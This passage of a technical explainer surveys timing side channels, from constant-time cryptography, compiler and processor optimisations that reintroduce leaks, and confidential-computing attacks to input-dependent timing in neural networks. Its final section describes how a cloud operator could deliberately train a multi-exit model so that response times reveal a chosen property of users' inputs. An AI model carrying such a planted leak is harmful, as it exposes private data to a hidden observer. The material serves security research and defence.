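Much more code of this kind will soon be in use. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, as Otto reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle joined Anthropic and OpenAI in supporting a faster move across the internet, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had brought their own switch forward from several years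 away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. Their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. Those weaknesses are unrelated to timing and don't affect the new US standards, but a hurried switch gives programmers less time to find timing flaws like KyberSlash.

SLH-DSA, another new signature standard, consists mostly of hash functions, and Trail of Bits found it relatively easy to implement without side channels. Its signatures are large, at roughly 8 to 50 kilobytes, but that hardly matters for a model file of many gigabytes.

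### Five versions of "constant time"

Not every project has followed all three rules. Brumley compares five models that programmers have used since 2004:

| Model | What it permits | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Program counter (2004–2005) | memory addresses that depend on secrets, but no such branches | cache attacks on AES and RSA |
| Traditional (2004–2006) | neither | branches added by compilers; variable-time instructions |
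| Intel scatter-gather (2005) | secret-dependent addresses within one cache line, but no such branches | CacheBleed |
| OpenSSL's policy (2019) | depends on the context and on what an attacker could do | attacks outside its scope |
| BoringSSL (2025) | branches and addresses that depend on the length of a variable-length secret | slow and fast loading of private keys |

The program counter model suited smart cards, whose simple processors had no caches and took the same time to read any address. Its designers acknowledged that this would not hold on other hardware. The traditional model assumes the attacker can see every code and data address. Some versions did not cover instructions such as division, so Kyber's reference code could follow the model and still leak.

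Intel's model was meant to avoid the overhead of reading whole tables. In 2005, after an attack on RSA, the company contributed code to OpenSSL that stored the precomputed powers in interleaved pieces. Each cache line held a piece of every power, so every lookup used the same lines in the same order, and only the position within each line depended on the secret. No published attack could recover that position at the time, although researchers had already warned against relying on this.

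In *CacheBleed*, Yarom, Genkin and Heninger showed how to detect which part of a cache line a program reads. Some Intel processors divide each cache line into banks, and when two reads from the same bank coincide, one is delayed by one cycle. By detecting these delays from another program on the same machine, they recovered 2,048-bit and 4,096-bit RSA keys from OpenSSL after observing 16,000 operations with the key. In its guidelines, Intel now tells programmers to read every table entry.

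Brumley concludes that "every relaxation of the traditional model has eventually been exploited". CacheBleed supports this well, but the evidence against the two most recent models is weaker. Brumley illustrates the limits of OpenSSL's policy partly with LadderLeak, an attack on elliptic-curve signatures that needs access to the same machine and about 8.6 billion signatures. The leak was real, but the policy had never promised to cover it. The case against BoringSSL, Google's offshoot of OpenSSL, rests on Brumley's own experiment, which found a leak with no known use.

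### When the specification causes the leak

All five models mainly concern code that programmers are free to rewrite, but some leaks come from specifications that programs must follow to communicate with each other. Older versions of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections, required the recipient to remove a message's padding before checking its MAC. The check took longer when more data was left, so its timing depended on the secret padding. The Lucky Thirteen attack exploited this in 2013 and affected virtually every implementation, because they all followed the same order of steps. Older TLS also required programs to strip leading zeros from a shared Diffie-Hellman secret, which made some secrets faster to process than others, and the Raccoon attack exploited that difference. SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote machines, also requires stripping leading zeros, but it uses fresh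 keys for each session, and Raccoon's discoverers could not exploit it there.

Even loading a key from a file can leak information about it. Key files usually store the key as text in an encoding called base64, and many libraries decoded each character by looking it up in a table, so the memory addresses they read depended on the key. Researchers partly recovered RSA keys by observing a single key load from the same machine. BoringSSL replaced the table with arithmetic in 2017, before anyone had published such an attack.

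Brumley looked for a similar problem in elliptic-curve keys. On the curve P-384, a private key is a number of up to 384 bits, and the standard requires files to store it as exactly 48 bytes, with leading zeros if necessary. Some software removes those zeros, as other encoding rules require for ordinary integers. OpenSSL and BoringSSL accept the shortened keys and do less work to load them.

To measure the difference, Brumley generated keys of 33 lengths, from 128 to 384 bits, and loaded each one 1,000 times from memory on an Intel desktop processor running at a fixed clock speed. He calculated how much a single timing reveals about the key's length. Identifying the length exactly would take about 5 bits. OpenSSL leaked 0.0031 bits and BoringSSL leaked 0.61, about 200 times as much, even though BoringSSL aims to protect against stronger attackers.

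A real attacker would want to know only whether a key is shortened at all, which is true of 1 random key in 256. The average loading times of shortened and full-length keys differed by 1.11 times the noise in BoringSSL and 0.098 times the noise in OpenSSL. Because the number of measurements needed scales with the inverse square of this ratio, an attacker should need about 130 times as many against OpenSSL. Brumley's estimates, which account for the rarity of short keys, roughly agree. By those estimates, an attacker needs about 50 timings of BoringSSL or 10,000 of OpenSSL to be 99.9% sure that a key is short.

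Collecting measurements is easy if a server reloads its key for every connection, but many servers load it once and keep it in memory. The leak also reveals little. Learning that a key is one byte short tells the attacker that its first 8 bits are zero, and further measurements add nothing. An attacker whose method works only on short keys could assume that the key is short without measuring anything, and would be right one time in 256. Brumley knows of no attack that uses the leak and sees little or no practical relevance in it.

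He nevertheless tried a defence in which a modified BoringSSL loads a full-length dummy key alongside the real one in a separate thread, and returns only when both are ready. An attacker then needs about a million timings instead of 50. This is a form of response-time equalisation and, like other forms, is weak against an attacking program on the same machine.

BoringSSL's maintainers acknowledged the leak but left the code alone. David Benjamin of Google, whom Bachmeyer quotes in *BoringSSL private key loading is not constant time* (2025), argued that the leak is unavoidable because a shorter key occupies less memory, which reveals its length before the library starts to read it. Refusing shortened keys would solve this, but nobody knows how many systems depend on them. Brumley thinks a defence that makes an attack 10,000 times as hard is worth having even if it is imperfect. That is a good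 argument for leaks that matter, but this defence would require a second thread for every key loaded, to hide information that is almost useless to an attacker. Operators can avoid the leak by storing P-384 keys at the full 48 bytes, since adding the missing zeros does not change the key.

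## How compilers and processors undo constant-time code

The three rules apply to source code, but the compiler rewrites that code before it runs, and the processor then reorders and shortens the work. Compiler writers and chip designers promise correct results but not a particular running time, so either step can bring back a leak the programmer removed.

### A disguised test

Pornin shows this with a function adapted from BearSSL, a cryptographic library he wrote. It copies array `b` over array `a` if the secret `x` is not zero, and otherwise leaves `a` as it was. In condensed form:

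```c
void copy_if(uint32_t x, size_t len,
             uint64_t *restrict a, const uint64_t *restrict b)
{
    uint64_t keep = -(uint64_t)(((x | -x) >> 31) ^ 1);
    for (size_t i = 0; i < len; i++)
        a[i] = (keep & a[i]) | (~keep & b[i]);
}
```

If `x` is not zero, either `x` or `-x` has its leftmost bit set, so shifting `x | -x` right by 31 places gives 1. The XOR turns this into 0, `keep` becomes all zeros, and the loop takes its values from `b`. If `x` is zero, `keep` is all ones and the loop writes back the old values of `a`. This formula avoids the test `x != 0`, which a compiler might turn into a branch.

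The trick worked around 2015, when Pornin wrote BearSSL. It no longer works with Clang 18.1.3, a version of one of the two main open-source C compilers. With optimization set to `-O3` for a 64-bit Intel or AMD processor, Clang produces machine code equivalent to this:

```c
if (len != 0 && x != 0)
    memcpy(a, b, 8 * len);
```

Clang detects that the formula tests for zero and that the loop either copies the whole array or changes nothing. The compiled function returns immediately when `x` is zero. Otherwise it calls the standard routine for copying memory, which takes longer and accesses different addresses. The test on `len` is harmless because the length is public.

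Pornin does not consider this a defect in Clang. Modern processors predict which way a branch will go and continue without waiting for the condition. In ordinary programs these predictions are usually right, so a branch is often faster than a mask. Predictions often fail on secret bits because they are close to random, but nothing in the C code marks `x` as secret.

Clang 18.1.3 still does not undo a more convoluted formula, in which Pornin folds `x` into a number from 0 to 3 and raises it to the fourth power modulo 5. The result is 0 for 0 and 1 for the other three values. He expects this to fail too, since a future compiler could try all four values.

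### Which optimizations cause the leaks

A compiler optimizes a program in dozens of separate steps, called passes. Geimer and Maurice (2025), in *Fun with flags*, traced leaks to individual passes. They took cryptographic functions from the BearSSL and MbedTLS libraries and added short examples that compilers were known to break. They compiled everything with Clang 12 and 18 and GCC 9 and 13, each at two optimization levels, which gave 152 programs. They used a tool to run each program with 16 random secrets and detect differences in its branches and memory addresses.

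Unlike Clang 12, Clang 18 added secret-dependent branches to BearSSL's code for RSA and elliptic-curve signatures. In both cases, the code reads a whole table and uses a mask to keep one entry, so the branch could reveal which entry it selects.

In the RSA code, Clang first replaces the mask with a "select", an internal operation that picks one of two values. This is still safe because Intel and AMD processors have a conditional-move instruction, cmov, that makes the choice without branching. Three later passes can each turn the select into a branch, and Geimer and Maurice had to disable all three. In GCC, they found leaks only in those of their short examples that use C's conditional operator, `a ? b : c`. GCC initially treats this operator as a branch and usually removes the branch later, but other passes can prevent this.

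| Compiler | Pass | How it leaves a branch | Flags that prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clang | loop unswitching | moves the choice outside the inner loop, then skips the loop if the mask is zero | `-mllvm --unswitch-threshold=1` |
| Clang | loop vectorization | handles several values at once, for which these processors have no cmov | `-fno-vectorize` |
| Clang | cmov conversion | replaces cmov with a branch that may save a memory read | `-mllvm --x86-cmov-converter=false` and `-mllvm --disable-cgp-select2branch=true` |
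| GCC | loop unswitching | moves the choice outside the loop | `-fno-unswitch-loops` |
| GCC | jump threading | merges tests with overlapping conditions | `-fno-thread-jumps` |
| GCC | path splitting | copies the end of a loop into both sides of a branch | `-fno-split-paths` |

Disabling optimizations at random can introduce new leaks. In the elliptic-curve code, Clang normally unrolls the inner loop, writing out the repetitions one after another, and then happens to restore the original masks. With unrolling disabled, vectorization introduced a leak there too.

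The flags in the table removed every leak from code whose source was constant-time. On average, they slowed BearSSL by 3.3% with Clang and 0.4% with GCC, and MbedTLS by less than 1% with Clang and 1.1% with GCC. Geimer and Maurice call the slowdown negligible because these averages are small compared with the variation between operations. That variation (a standard deviation of 8.2 percentage points for BearSSL with Clang) also means some operations may slow down noticeably, so an operator should time the ones it uses.

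The flags are a good precaution, but they don't guarantee constant-time code. The experiment covered only 19 test cases on one family of processors, and its tool could find leaks only in code that ran. Two of the three Clang fixes rely on undocumented options, which a later version could change without notice.

Leaks of this kind also occur on other processors. Trail of Bits' *Constant-Time Coding Support in LLVM* (2025) cites an ETH Zürich study that found compiler-introduced leaks in well-regarded cryptographic libraries over 44,604 experiments. The reference code for Kyber, the key-agreement method affected by KyberSlash, uses a mask to turn each secret message bit into either 0 or 1,665, and Clang's cmov conversion replaced the mask with a branch on the bit. Antoon Purnal found this leak in 2024 and used it to recover a complete secret key in less than ten minutes.

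### Hiding values from the compiler

The usual repair is a value barrier, which prevents the compiler from drawing conclusions about a value. In GCC and Clang it can be a single line:

```c
__asm__ ("" : "+r" (x));
```

This inserts an empty piece of assembly language marked as possibly changing `x`. It adds no instruction to the program, but the compiler cannot assume anything about `x` from that line on. Pornin repairs his function by splitting the 31-place shift into shifts of 16 and 15 places, with the barrier between them. The compiler then cannot deduce that the final result is always 0 or 1, so it keeps the masks.

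The inline assembly barrier works only if the compiler does not optimize the assembly. GCC and Clang do not, but a compiler for Sun's SPARC computers optimized it like any other code, and Microsoft's compiler does not accept inline assembly for 64-bit Intel and AMD processors.

Daniel J. Bernstein's library cryptoint provides functions that use such techniques to compare, select and shift integers. On common processors, the functions use short pieces of assembly. Elsewhere, they use a variable that always holds zero but must be reread from memory each time, so the compiler cannot treat it as a constant. The library saves programmers from inventing their own techniques, but they must still use it for every operation on a secret.

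Writing the whole routine in assembly avoids the compiler, but it requires a separate version for each processor family, and each version is another chance to make mistakes. RustCrypto uses assembly only for the selection, with cmov on Intel and AMD processors and the equivalent csel on Arm. On other processors it falls back on portable code that isn't guaranteed to run in constant time.

Researchers have also built compilers that provably preserve constant-time behaviour, including an extended version of CompCert. Geimer and Maurice note that few projects use them, because they support fewer processors and produce slower programs than GCC or Clang.

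### A constant-time operation for LLVM

Trail of Bits, a security company, has proposed adding a selection guaranteed to run in constant time to LLVM, the compiler components on which Clang and the Rust compiler are built. A programmer would write `__builtin_ct_select(cond, a, b)` instead of a mask. According to Trail of Bits' *[RFC] Constant-Time Coding Support*, Clang would translate this into an operation that the optimization passes do not rewrite. In the last step, the compiler would replace it with cmov, csel or a mask, depending on the processor.

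The proposal covers only leaks through branches. It does not prevent leaks through division or secret-dependent memory addresses, and a programmer can still branch on the selected value on the next line.

Eli Friedman, an LLVM reviewer, objected that protecting one operation is not enough when the compiler has no concept of a secret value. He wanted a separate type for secrets that allows only safe operations. Simon Tatham, who maintains the remote-login program PuTTY, would also prefer to label his variables as secret and have the compiler reject any unsafe use, including his own mistakes. Trail of Bits replied that this would require changing the C language. Another participant argued that people who write cryptography in C now have the entire problem and would be thrilled to have 99% of it solved.

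That seems a sound argument for accepting the operation, which a secret type would need anyway. Labels are less reliable, because LLVM's passes may discard them. This problem could be avoided by labelling public values instead of secret ones, so that losing a label slows the program but doesn't expose a secret. Akshay K (2026), in *Add llvm.ct.select intrinsic with generic SelectionDAG lowering*, found this idea interesting.

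How compilers should handle processors without special support is also unsettled. Trail of Bits first planned to make compilation fail on them, then tried using masks instead, but acknowledged that later compiler passes might still produce branches on some processors, such as RISC-V.

The feature was further from release than early announcements suggested. Trail of Bits' *Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code* promised it for "a future LLVM release" and reported that code stayed constant-time at every optimization level in initial tests. But Friedman (2025), reviewing *Add __builtin_ct_select for constant-time selection*, remained sceptical of the approach. On 15 May 2026 another reviewer, Arsenault (2026), pointed out a missing test in the same patch, and a week later Alexandre (2026) posted a further revision in *Native ct.select support for ARM64*.

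LLVM's *Clang Release Notes* for version 23.1.0 do not list `__builtin_ct_select` among the new functions. LLVM's draft notes for version 24 list several new internal operations but not this one. These lists are not exhaustive, but there is no sign that the patches have been merged, so programmers should assume their compiler lacks the feature. They can check with `__has_builtin(__builtin_ct_select)` and use a value barrier if it is missing.

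### Python and just-in-time compilers

Much of the software around a language model is written in Python, which gives programmers even less control over timing. The standard Python interpreter runs a prepared routine for each small instruction in a program. These routines contain their own branches, such as a check for whether an integer is small enough for a faster method. Since version 3.11, the interpreter has also replaced frequently used instructions with versions specialized for the kinds of values it has seen, and it returns to the slower general version when a different kind appears. Python code in an AI service should therefore pass keys and tags to compiled functions such as `secrets.compare_digest` and do no arithmetic on them itself.

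Just-in-time (JIT) compilers, which translate a program while it runs, make the problem harder. JavaScript engines, Java, WebAssembly and some versions of Python use them. Pornin points out that a JIT compiler can optimize code based on the data it observes. If a server encrypts many messages with the same key, the compiler might treat that key as a constant and optimize the code for it. If that assumption is wrong, the compiler may have to recompile, and the delay may be much easier to measure than a single branch. The developer also cannot inspect the machine code in advance, because it does not exist until the program runs on the user's computer.

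Even hand-written assembly may pass through a JIT compiler. Apple's Rosetta 2 translates programs built for Intel processors to run on Arm-based Macs. Some Nvidia processors, including the Tegra X2 and Xavier, have a built-in JIT compiler that translates the most frequently used routines from ordinary Arm instructions into an undocumented internal form.

### Instructions whose time depends on their data

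Even if the compiler keeps every mask, the processor may still take longer on some values than on others, and not only in division. The Arm Cortex-A53 and A55, for example, finish a 64-bit multiplication early if one of the numbers fits into 32 bits.

Intel and Arm publish lists of instructions whose timing does not depend on the data, but many newer processors guarantee this only in a special mode. Intel calls this mode data operand independent timing (DOIT) and Arm calls it data-independent timing (DIT). Intel's list includes cmov and integer multiplication but not division or floating-point arithmetic, the kind that neural networks mostly use.

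Intel's promise that the listed instructions take constant time always applies on processors from before the Ice Lake and Gracemont designs. On later ones, it applies only when the operating system has turned on a special mode by setting a bit in a control register that ordinary programs cannot write to. Pornin found that, as of early 2025, the listed instructions took constant time even without the mode, but that the mode also disables other features that can leak, such as some kinds of prefetching. An application developer who needs Intel's promise on these later processors therefore depends on whoever configures the operating system.

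On Arm processors that support DIT, an ordinary program can switch it on. Apple's M-series supports it, but most other Arm processors did not in early 2025. A program that tries to switch on DIT may crash if the processor doesn't support it.

LLVM's developers mostly agree that the compiler should not switch these modes on. Tatham wants to switch them on himself, once for each group of cryptographic operations, because switching can take time. Tatham (2025) also noted in *Add llvm.ct.select intrinsic with generic SelectionDAG lowering* that even a guaranteed selection may be constant-time only while DIT is on. Another proposal in the discussion would have programmers mark the sections that handle secrets and let the operating system supply the code that runs at the start and end of each. An operating system update could then protect existing programs when researchers discover a new leak.

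### Guesses inside the processor

Processors can also leak secrets through speculative execution, which the Spectre attacks exploit. The processor predicts the outcome of a branch and continues before the outcome is known. Suppose a program checks that a public index lies within an array before reading from it. The processor may predict that the check will succeed, read past the end of the array, and use the secret it finds there as a memory address. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the data it loaded stays in the cache, where another program can detect it. The source code may still follow all three rules, because the unsafe read happens only during the mispredicted execution. Programmers can add an instruction that makes the processor wait after such a check, but this slows the program. Trail of Bits' proposed operation does not prevent this leak.

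Prefetchers load data into the cache before a program requests it. Most look for regular patterns of addresses, but some recent ones also examine the data itself and load from any value that resembles an address. Chen, Wang and colleagues exploited this on Apple processors in *GoFetch* (2024) to attack code that never uses a secret as an address. The attacker sends the victim program an input chosen so that an intermediate result resembles an address only if a guess about the key is correct. If it does, the prefetcher loads from that address, and an attacking program on the same machine can detect the change in the cache.

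A participant in the LLVM discussion pointed out that switching on DIT did not disable this prefetcher on Apple's M1 and M2. The prefetcher can even react to secrets that the program is not using, if they are stored near public data that the program reads. Keeping secrets in separate memory, and making that memory inaccessible when the program does not need it, would reduce the danger. Recent Intel processors have similar prefetchers, but Pornin knew of no working attack on them in early 2025.

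Another optimization that affects the masks themselves is the "silent store", which skips writing to memory if the new value equals the old one. Pornin's function writes the old values of `a` back when `x` is zero, so a processor that skipped all such writes would reveal `x` even if the compiler had changed nothing. Some Intel processors skip writing zeros over zeros.

*Testing Side-Channel Security of Cryptographic Implementations against Future Microarchitectures* (Barthe, Böhme and colleagues, 2024) examines 18 proposed processor optimizations and describes what each would reveal. It tests 25 implementations of eight cryptographic methods, taken from five popular libraries. Every implementation would leak under at least some of the optimizations, in some cases enough to recover a key. Some of the leaks arise only because of the techniques that make code constant-time today. For instance,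 if a processor took a shortcut whenever it combined a value with zero, a mask of all zeros would be faster than a mask of all ones. Chip makers may never adopt many of these optimizations, but the results show how much today's constant-time code relies on hardware choices that programmers do not control.

Clock speed can also reveal secrets, and neither DIT nor DOIT prevents this. Hertzbleed attacked SIKE, a proposed post-quantum method that mathematicians later broke by other means. The attack sent inputs that made much of the calculation work on zeros when the next key bit had a particular value. Processing zeros takes less power, which let the processor run at a higher clock speed and answer sooner. These timing differences revealed complete keys over a network from two constant-time implementations. Fixing the clock speed closes the leak but can make the whole machine much slower, so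 rejecting the unusual inputs is the less disruptive defence where the method allows it.

### When the operator is the suspect

Confidential computing protects a program from the company that runs the machine. The processor encrypts the program's memory and signs an attestation of which software is running. The model's provider could then answer the patient's question on rented servers without letting the cloud company read the question. But the cloud company still controls when the program runs, what else shares the processor and where the program's data is stored in physical memory.

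This control removes most of the noise that protects against remote attackers. *SGX-Step* (Van Bulck, Piessens and Strackx, 2017) uses a timer to interrupt a program after every instruction, even when the program is protected by SGX, Intel's earlier version of the technology. The operator can then count the instructions on each side of a branch that depends on a secret. Delaying the final answer doesn't prevent this, so constant-time code matters more here than on an ordinary server.

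Even constant-time code may leak secrets through encrypted memory. AMD's SEV, which protects whole virtual machines, encrypts memory so that the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. In Pornin's function, the encrypted contents of `a` stay the same if `x` is zero and almost certainly change otherwise. An operator who can read the encrypted memory learns `x` without measuring time. Li, Zhang and colleagues used this weakness in *CipherLeaks* (2021) to recover RSA and elliptic-curve keys from OpenSSL's constant-time code by watching the encrypted copies of the processor's registers. A later study found that any page of memory could leak in the same way.

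Newer AMD processors can hide the encrypted memory from the operator's software, but an operator can still attach equipment to the memory modules. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al., 2025) did this for less than $1,000 and extracted keys from current Intel and AMD systems, including some attestation keys. Intel and AMD do not promise protection against such physical attacks, so customers who use confidential computing are still trusting whoever has physical access to the machines.

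### Is constant-time coding becoming infeasible?

Pornin argues that writing code that stays constant-time on most compilers and processors is already nearly impossible and will become harder. Compilers improve by finding shortcuts, so code that hides its purpose from the compiler works only until a compiler recognises it. Writing in assembly avoids the compiler, but processors increasingly make similar optimizations internally, where nobody outside the manufacturer can inspect the result. A guarantee would have to hold at every layer, from the programming language down to the circuits, so the makers of all these layers would have to cooperate and disclose designs they keep secret for commercial reasons. He doubts that they will, because cryptography is a small part of what computers do.

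Geimer and Maurice traced the leaks in their tests to a few compiler passes, which suggests that the problem is more manageable than having to work around new optimizations indefinitely. Trail of Bits' proposed operation would explicitly instruct the compiler to preserve constant-time code. Programmers would no longer have to disguise that code from the optimizer, so better optimization would not threaten it. However, the proposal's slow progress through review supports Pornin's doubts about whether compiler developers will put security before speed.

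Pornin names the processor modes DIT and DOIT as exceptions to his pessimism and wants more of them. A participant in the LLVM discussion argued that if a calculation uses only instructions on Arm's list, and DIT is on, one can prove that its timing is independent of the data. This is the strongest reply to Pornin's pessimism, but such a proof covers only instruction timing, not clock speed or encrypted memory. Pornin also objects that manufacturers make the modes optional, leave them off by default and warn that they may slow the processor.

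Pornin's case is most convincing for general-purpose libraries, whose developers cannot know which compilers and processors people will use. An AI provider with its own servers can choose a processor with a documented constant-time mode, fix the compiler version and check the machine code of every build. Pornin accepts that constant-time code is achievable on such a narrow target. He also thinks general-purpose libraries should keep following constant-time rules, because doing so removes the largest leaks, and many attackers cannot measure a difference of a dozen processor cycles.

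Pornin recommends using each key only briefly where possible, since most attacks need many measurements of the same key. A server can create a new key for each connection's key exchange, but it has to keep the key that proves its identity. Short-lived keys also do not protect the data. Pornin stresses that anything worth encrypting deserves the same care as the keys whenever a program processes it. In an AI service, that includes the patient's question and every calculation the model performs on it.

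## Neural network computations whose time depends on the input

Most of a neural network's work is multiplying matrices (tables of numbers), which is nearly constant-time by nature. Multiplying a table of m rows and k columns by one of k rows and n columns takes m × k × n multiplications, whatever the numbers are, and the program reads the same memory addresses in the same order. For a 1,000-token prompt, a layer with 4,096 × 4,096 weights (the numbers a model learns in training) takes about 16.8 billion multiplications. A question about an HIV drug and one about hay fever therefore need the same number of multiplications if they have the same number of tokens. Their running times can still differ slightly, because Intel's constant-time guarantee does not cover floating-point arithmetic and the clock speed can change with the data.

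Larger differences arise where a program avoids work or chooses between two paths. For example, multiplying by zero adds nothing to a sum, so some software and chips skip it. If 600 of 1,000 inputs are zero, only 400 multiplications remain, and the running time reveals that count. A dense routine, which also multiplies the zeros, removes this leak but loses the time saved by skipping them. Even on dense hardware, timing can depend on zeros. *GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) cites an attack called Thor on AMX, the matrix unit in recent Intel server processors. When AMX is in its lowest power state, the time a multiplication takes reveals how many zeros it contains.

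### Max pooling in PyTorch

Networks that process images often use max pooling, which keeps only the largest number in each small window, such as 3 × 3. PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks, found that number on ordinary processors with a branch. In condensed form:

```c
if (val > maxval) {
    maxval = val;
    maxindex = index;
}
```

The two assignments run each time the program reads a value larger than all the previous ones. Nine numbers in rising order trigger them nine times, the same numbers in falling order only once, and a random order 2.8 times on average. A layer has many windows, and pictures of the same kind of object tend to produce similar numbers in them, so the total time depends on what the picture shows.

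In *On the Evaluation of User Privacy in Deep Neural Networks*, Shukla, Alam and colleagues (2022) timed a network that sorts small pictures into ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. On an Intel Xeon processor, the median running times distinguished 43 of the 45 possible pairs of classes. When they timed each layer separately, the times for the two max-pooling layers distinguished 45 and 44 pairs. After they replaced max pooling with average pooling, which needs no input-dependent branch, the times for those layers distinguished fewer than half of the pairs.

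In one attack, a customer of an image service times another customer's requests. The attacker first trains a small classifier on the times of pictures whose classes they know, then applies it to the victim's times. The classifier identified the right class in 99.35% of tests, but each guess used 100 pictures of the same class, each timed 500 times with a clock inside the program. The experiment shows that timing leaks the class, but not that an attacker could classify a single patient's scan from one request.

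Differentially private training did not help, and the attack still reached 99.2%. The training adds noise so that a model reveals little about any one training example, but it does not remove the branch.

The repair adds two lines of code. It puts the new value and the old maximum into a two-element array and uses the comparison result, 0 or 1, as the index of the one to keep. The program now makes the same assignments for every value, and the attack's accuracy fell to 12%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. But the array index still depends on the data, which breaks the rule about memory addresses, so a masked selection would be safer.

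Shukla and colleagues reported the leak to Meta, PyTorch's developer, in January 2022. A month later, Meta accepted it as valid but said only that the team might make changes, so anyone who runs such a network on an ordinary processor should check their own version of `MaxPoolKernel.cpp` for the branch. Language models generally do not use max pooling.

### Overlapping boxes in object detectors

An object detector usually draws several overlapping boxes around each object. A conventional program then keeps the box with the highest score, deletes those that overlap it too much, and repeats this until it has kept or deleted every box. The number of comparisons is roughly the number of boxes times the number of objects.

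In *The Adversarial Implications of Variable-Time Inference*, Biton, Misra and colleagues (2023) ran the object detector YOLOv3 on 1,500 photographs with up to 50 objects each. The neural network took a fixed time to run, but removing redundant bounding boxes took longer when there were more of them. The total time therefore reveals roughly how many objects a picture contains, and the pattern remained visible over a network connection.

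A constant-time version would always have to take as long as the worst case, which for this method can be minutes or even hours. Capping the number of boxes would reduce this to a practical time. If every picture has exactly 300 boxes, including dummies where necessary, comparing every pair always takes 44,850 comparisons, and masks can record which boxes to delete. The detector would lose any boxes beyond the cap. Biton and colleagues point to newer detectors that need no box removal and perform about as well.

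### Activation functions in 88 or 108 cycles

Between matrix multiplications, a network passes each number through an activation function. ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Sigmoid maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and tanh maps it into −1 to 1. GELU and Swish, common in language models, multiply each number by the value of a similar S-shaped curve at that number.

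*A Constant-Time Implementation Methodology for Activation Functions on Microcontrollers* (Tyvodar, Rechberger and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for activation functions on an Arm Cortex-M4, a small processor for embedded devices, running at 84 MHz. The ordinary ReLU took about 12 cycles, sigmoid about 221 and tanh about 403. The times for sigmoid and tanh also varied with the input. An observer could therefore learn which function a secret model uses and something about the numbers passing through it.

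They first tested an existing defence that adds a random delay to each call. On a plot, the times of the three functions then looked alike. To get past the delay, Tyvodar and colleagues used a template attack, in which the attacker first measures known functions to learn what their times look like. From 10,000 timings of each, they calculated these averages:

| Function | Average without delay (µs) | Average with random delay (µs) |
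|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.14 | 9.96 |
| Sigmoid | 2.63 | 12.38 |
| tanh | 4.80 | 14.52 |

They then timed an unknown function repeatedly and calculated which template fitted best. The right one stood out after about 2,000 timings, but fewer should be enough. The delayed times have a standard deviation of about 4.5 microseconds, so by the reasoning behind the sample-size formula in the first section, about 50 timings would distinguish sigmoid from tanh 95% of the time. The delay slowed calls by nearly 10 microseconds on average but barely changed the gaps between the functions' average times. The attack identified which function ran but not its input.

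The constant-time method starts by replacing the library's tanh with a fixed formula:

tanh(x) ≈ x · (1 + (5/39)x² + (2/715)x⁴ + (1/135135)x⁶) / (1 + (6/13)x² + (10/429)x⁴ + (4/19305)x⁶)

This is a Padé approximation, a fraction of two polynomials that follows a function closely near zero. Computing it takes the same additions, multiplications and single division for every x. For x = 1 it gives 0.761594, which matches tanh to six decimal places. It fails farther from zero, because the fraction reaches 1 at about x = 4.97 and keeps rising, whereas tanh never exceeds 1. The program must therefore return 1 for inputs above 4.97 and −1 for inputs below −4.97.

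A branch would reveal which of these cases applied, so the program prepares every possible result and selects one with a mask, as constant-time cryptography does. C does not allow bitwise operations on floating-point numbers, so the program treats the 32 bits that store each number as an integer.

The same fraction also works for the other curves, because sigmoid is ½ + ½ tanh(x/2), Swish is x times sigmoid, and GELU has a well-known approximation that uses tanh.

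The last step, cycle alignment, makes all the functions take the same amount of time. ReLU needs far less computation than the others, so its protected version also does arithmetic from the tanh formula and discards the result. A few no-op instructions fill any remaining cycles.

With ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, every call took 88 cycles for inputs from −8 to 8 in steps of 0.01. With GELU and Swish added, every call took 108 cycles for inputs from −500 to 500 in steps of 1. The table shows the results for the wider range.

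| Function | Ordinary version (average cycles) | Protected version (cycles) | Largest measured error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 9 | 108 | none |
| Sigmoid | 161 | 108 | 0.00005 |
| tanh | 157 | 108 | 0.00009 |
| GELU | 103 | 108 | 0.0004 |
| Swish | 174 | 108 | 0.001 |

Sigmoid, tanh and Swish became about a third faster, because the fraction takes less computation than an exponential. ReLU became 12 times slower. The loss of accuracy is small, but testing only whole numbers understates it for Swish. The protected version returns 0 for every input below −8, while the true value just below −8 is about −0.0027. Tyvodar and colleagues tested single functions, so they did not measure whether such errors change the answers of a complete network.

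The cycle counts apply only to this chip and compiler. The formula contains a division, which takes variable time on many other processors. C's conditional operator compiled to constant-time code for ReLU but not for the other functions, and whole-program optimization could undo the masks.

Giving all five functions the same duration is worthwhile only if the model's design is secret. For a published model, each function only needs to take the same time for every input, and the ordinary ReLU already did, at 9 cycles.

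### Early exits

A multi-exit network can stop before its last layer. At several points, a small classifier makes a prediction. If its confidence passes a threshold, such as 0.9, the network returns that prediction and skips the remaining layers, so easy inputs finish sooner than hard ones. As in a cascade of safety checks, the network branches on private data, but the branch skips whole layers instead of a few instructions.

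In *Weaponizing the Exit*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how well latency reveals which exit an input takes. On a gaming GPU, an image network with six exits took 0.41 milliseconds on average to reach the first and 1.96 to reach the last, and the researchers identified the right exit more than 99% of the time. Inside an SGX enclave, which is meant to keep data private from the machine's operator, the times ranged from 2.27 to 18.37 milliseconds, so the exits were even easier to tell apart.

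The exit reveals information about the input because it depends on how confident the network was. Tian and colleagues cite earlier work that inferred an input's predicted class this way. They also report that Akinsanya and Brennan showed in 2024 that timing can reveal whether an input was adversarial, meaning slightly altered to make the network misclassify it. This is likely because the alteration changes the network's confidence in its early layers, even if a person sees no difference. An attacker testing such alterations can use response times as feedback even if the service returns no answer.

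Those attacks rely on what a network leaks by accident. Tian and colleagues asked what happens if a cloud company supplies a model it has deliberately altered to leak more. The company cannot read its customers' inputs or the model's outputs, which stay inside an enclave, but it can time each request. It chooses a property to detect, which can be unrelated to the model's task. For instance, a model that estimates age from photographs could send pictures of white men to one particular exit.

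To build such a model, the company first trains an ordinary multi-exit network, then trains it further on examples with and without the property. The extra training makes the network confident about inputs with the property at the chosen exit and less confident about the others. It does the reverse at all earlier exits, so that the network does not stop processing inputs with the property too soon.

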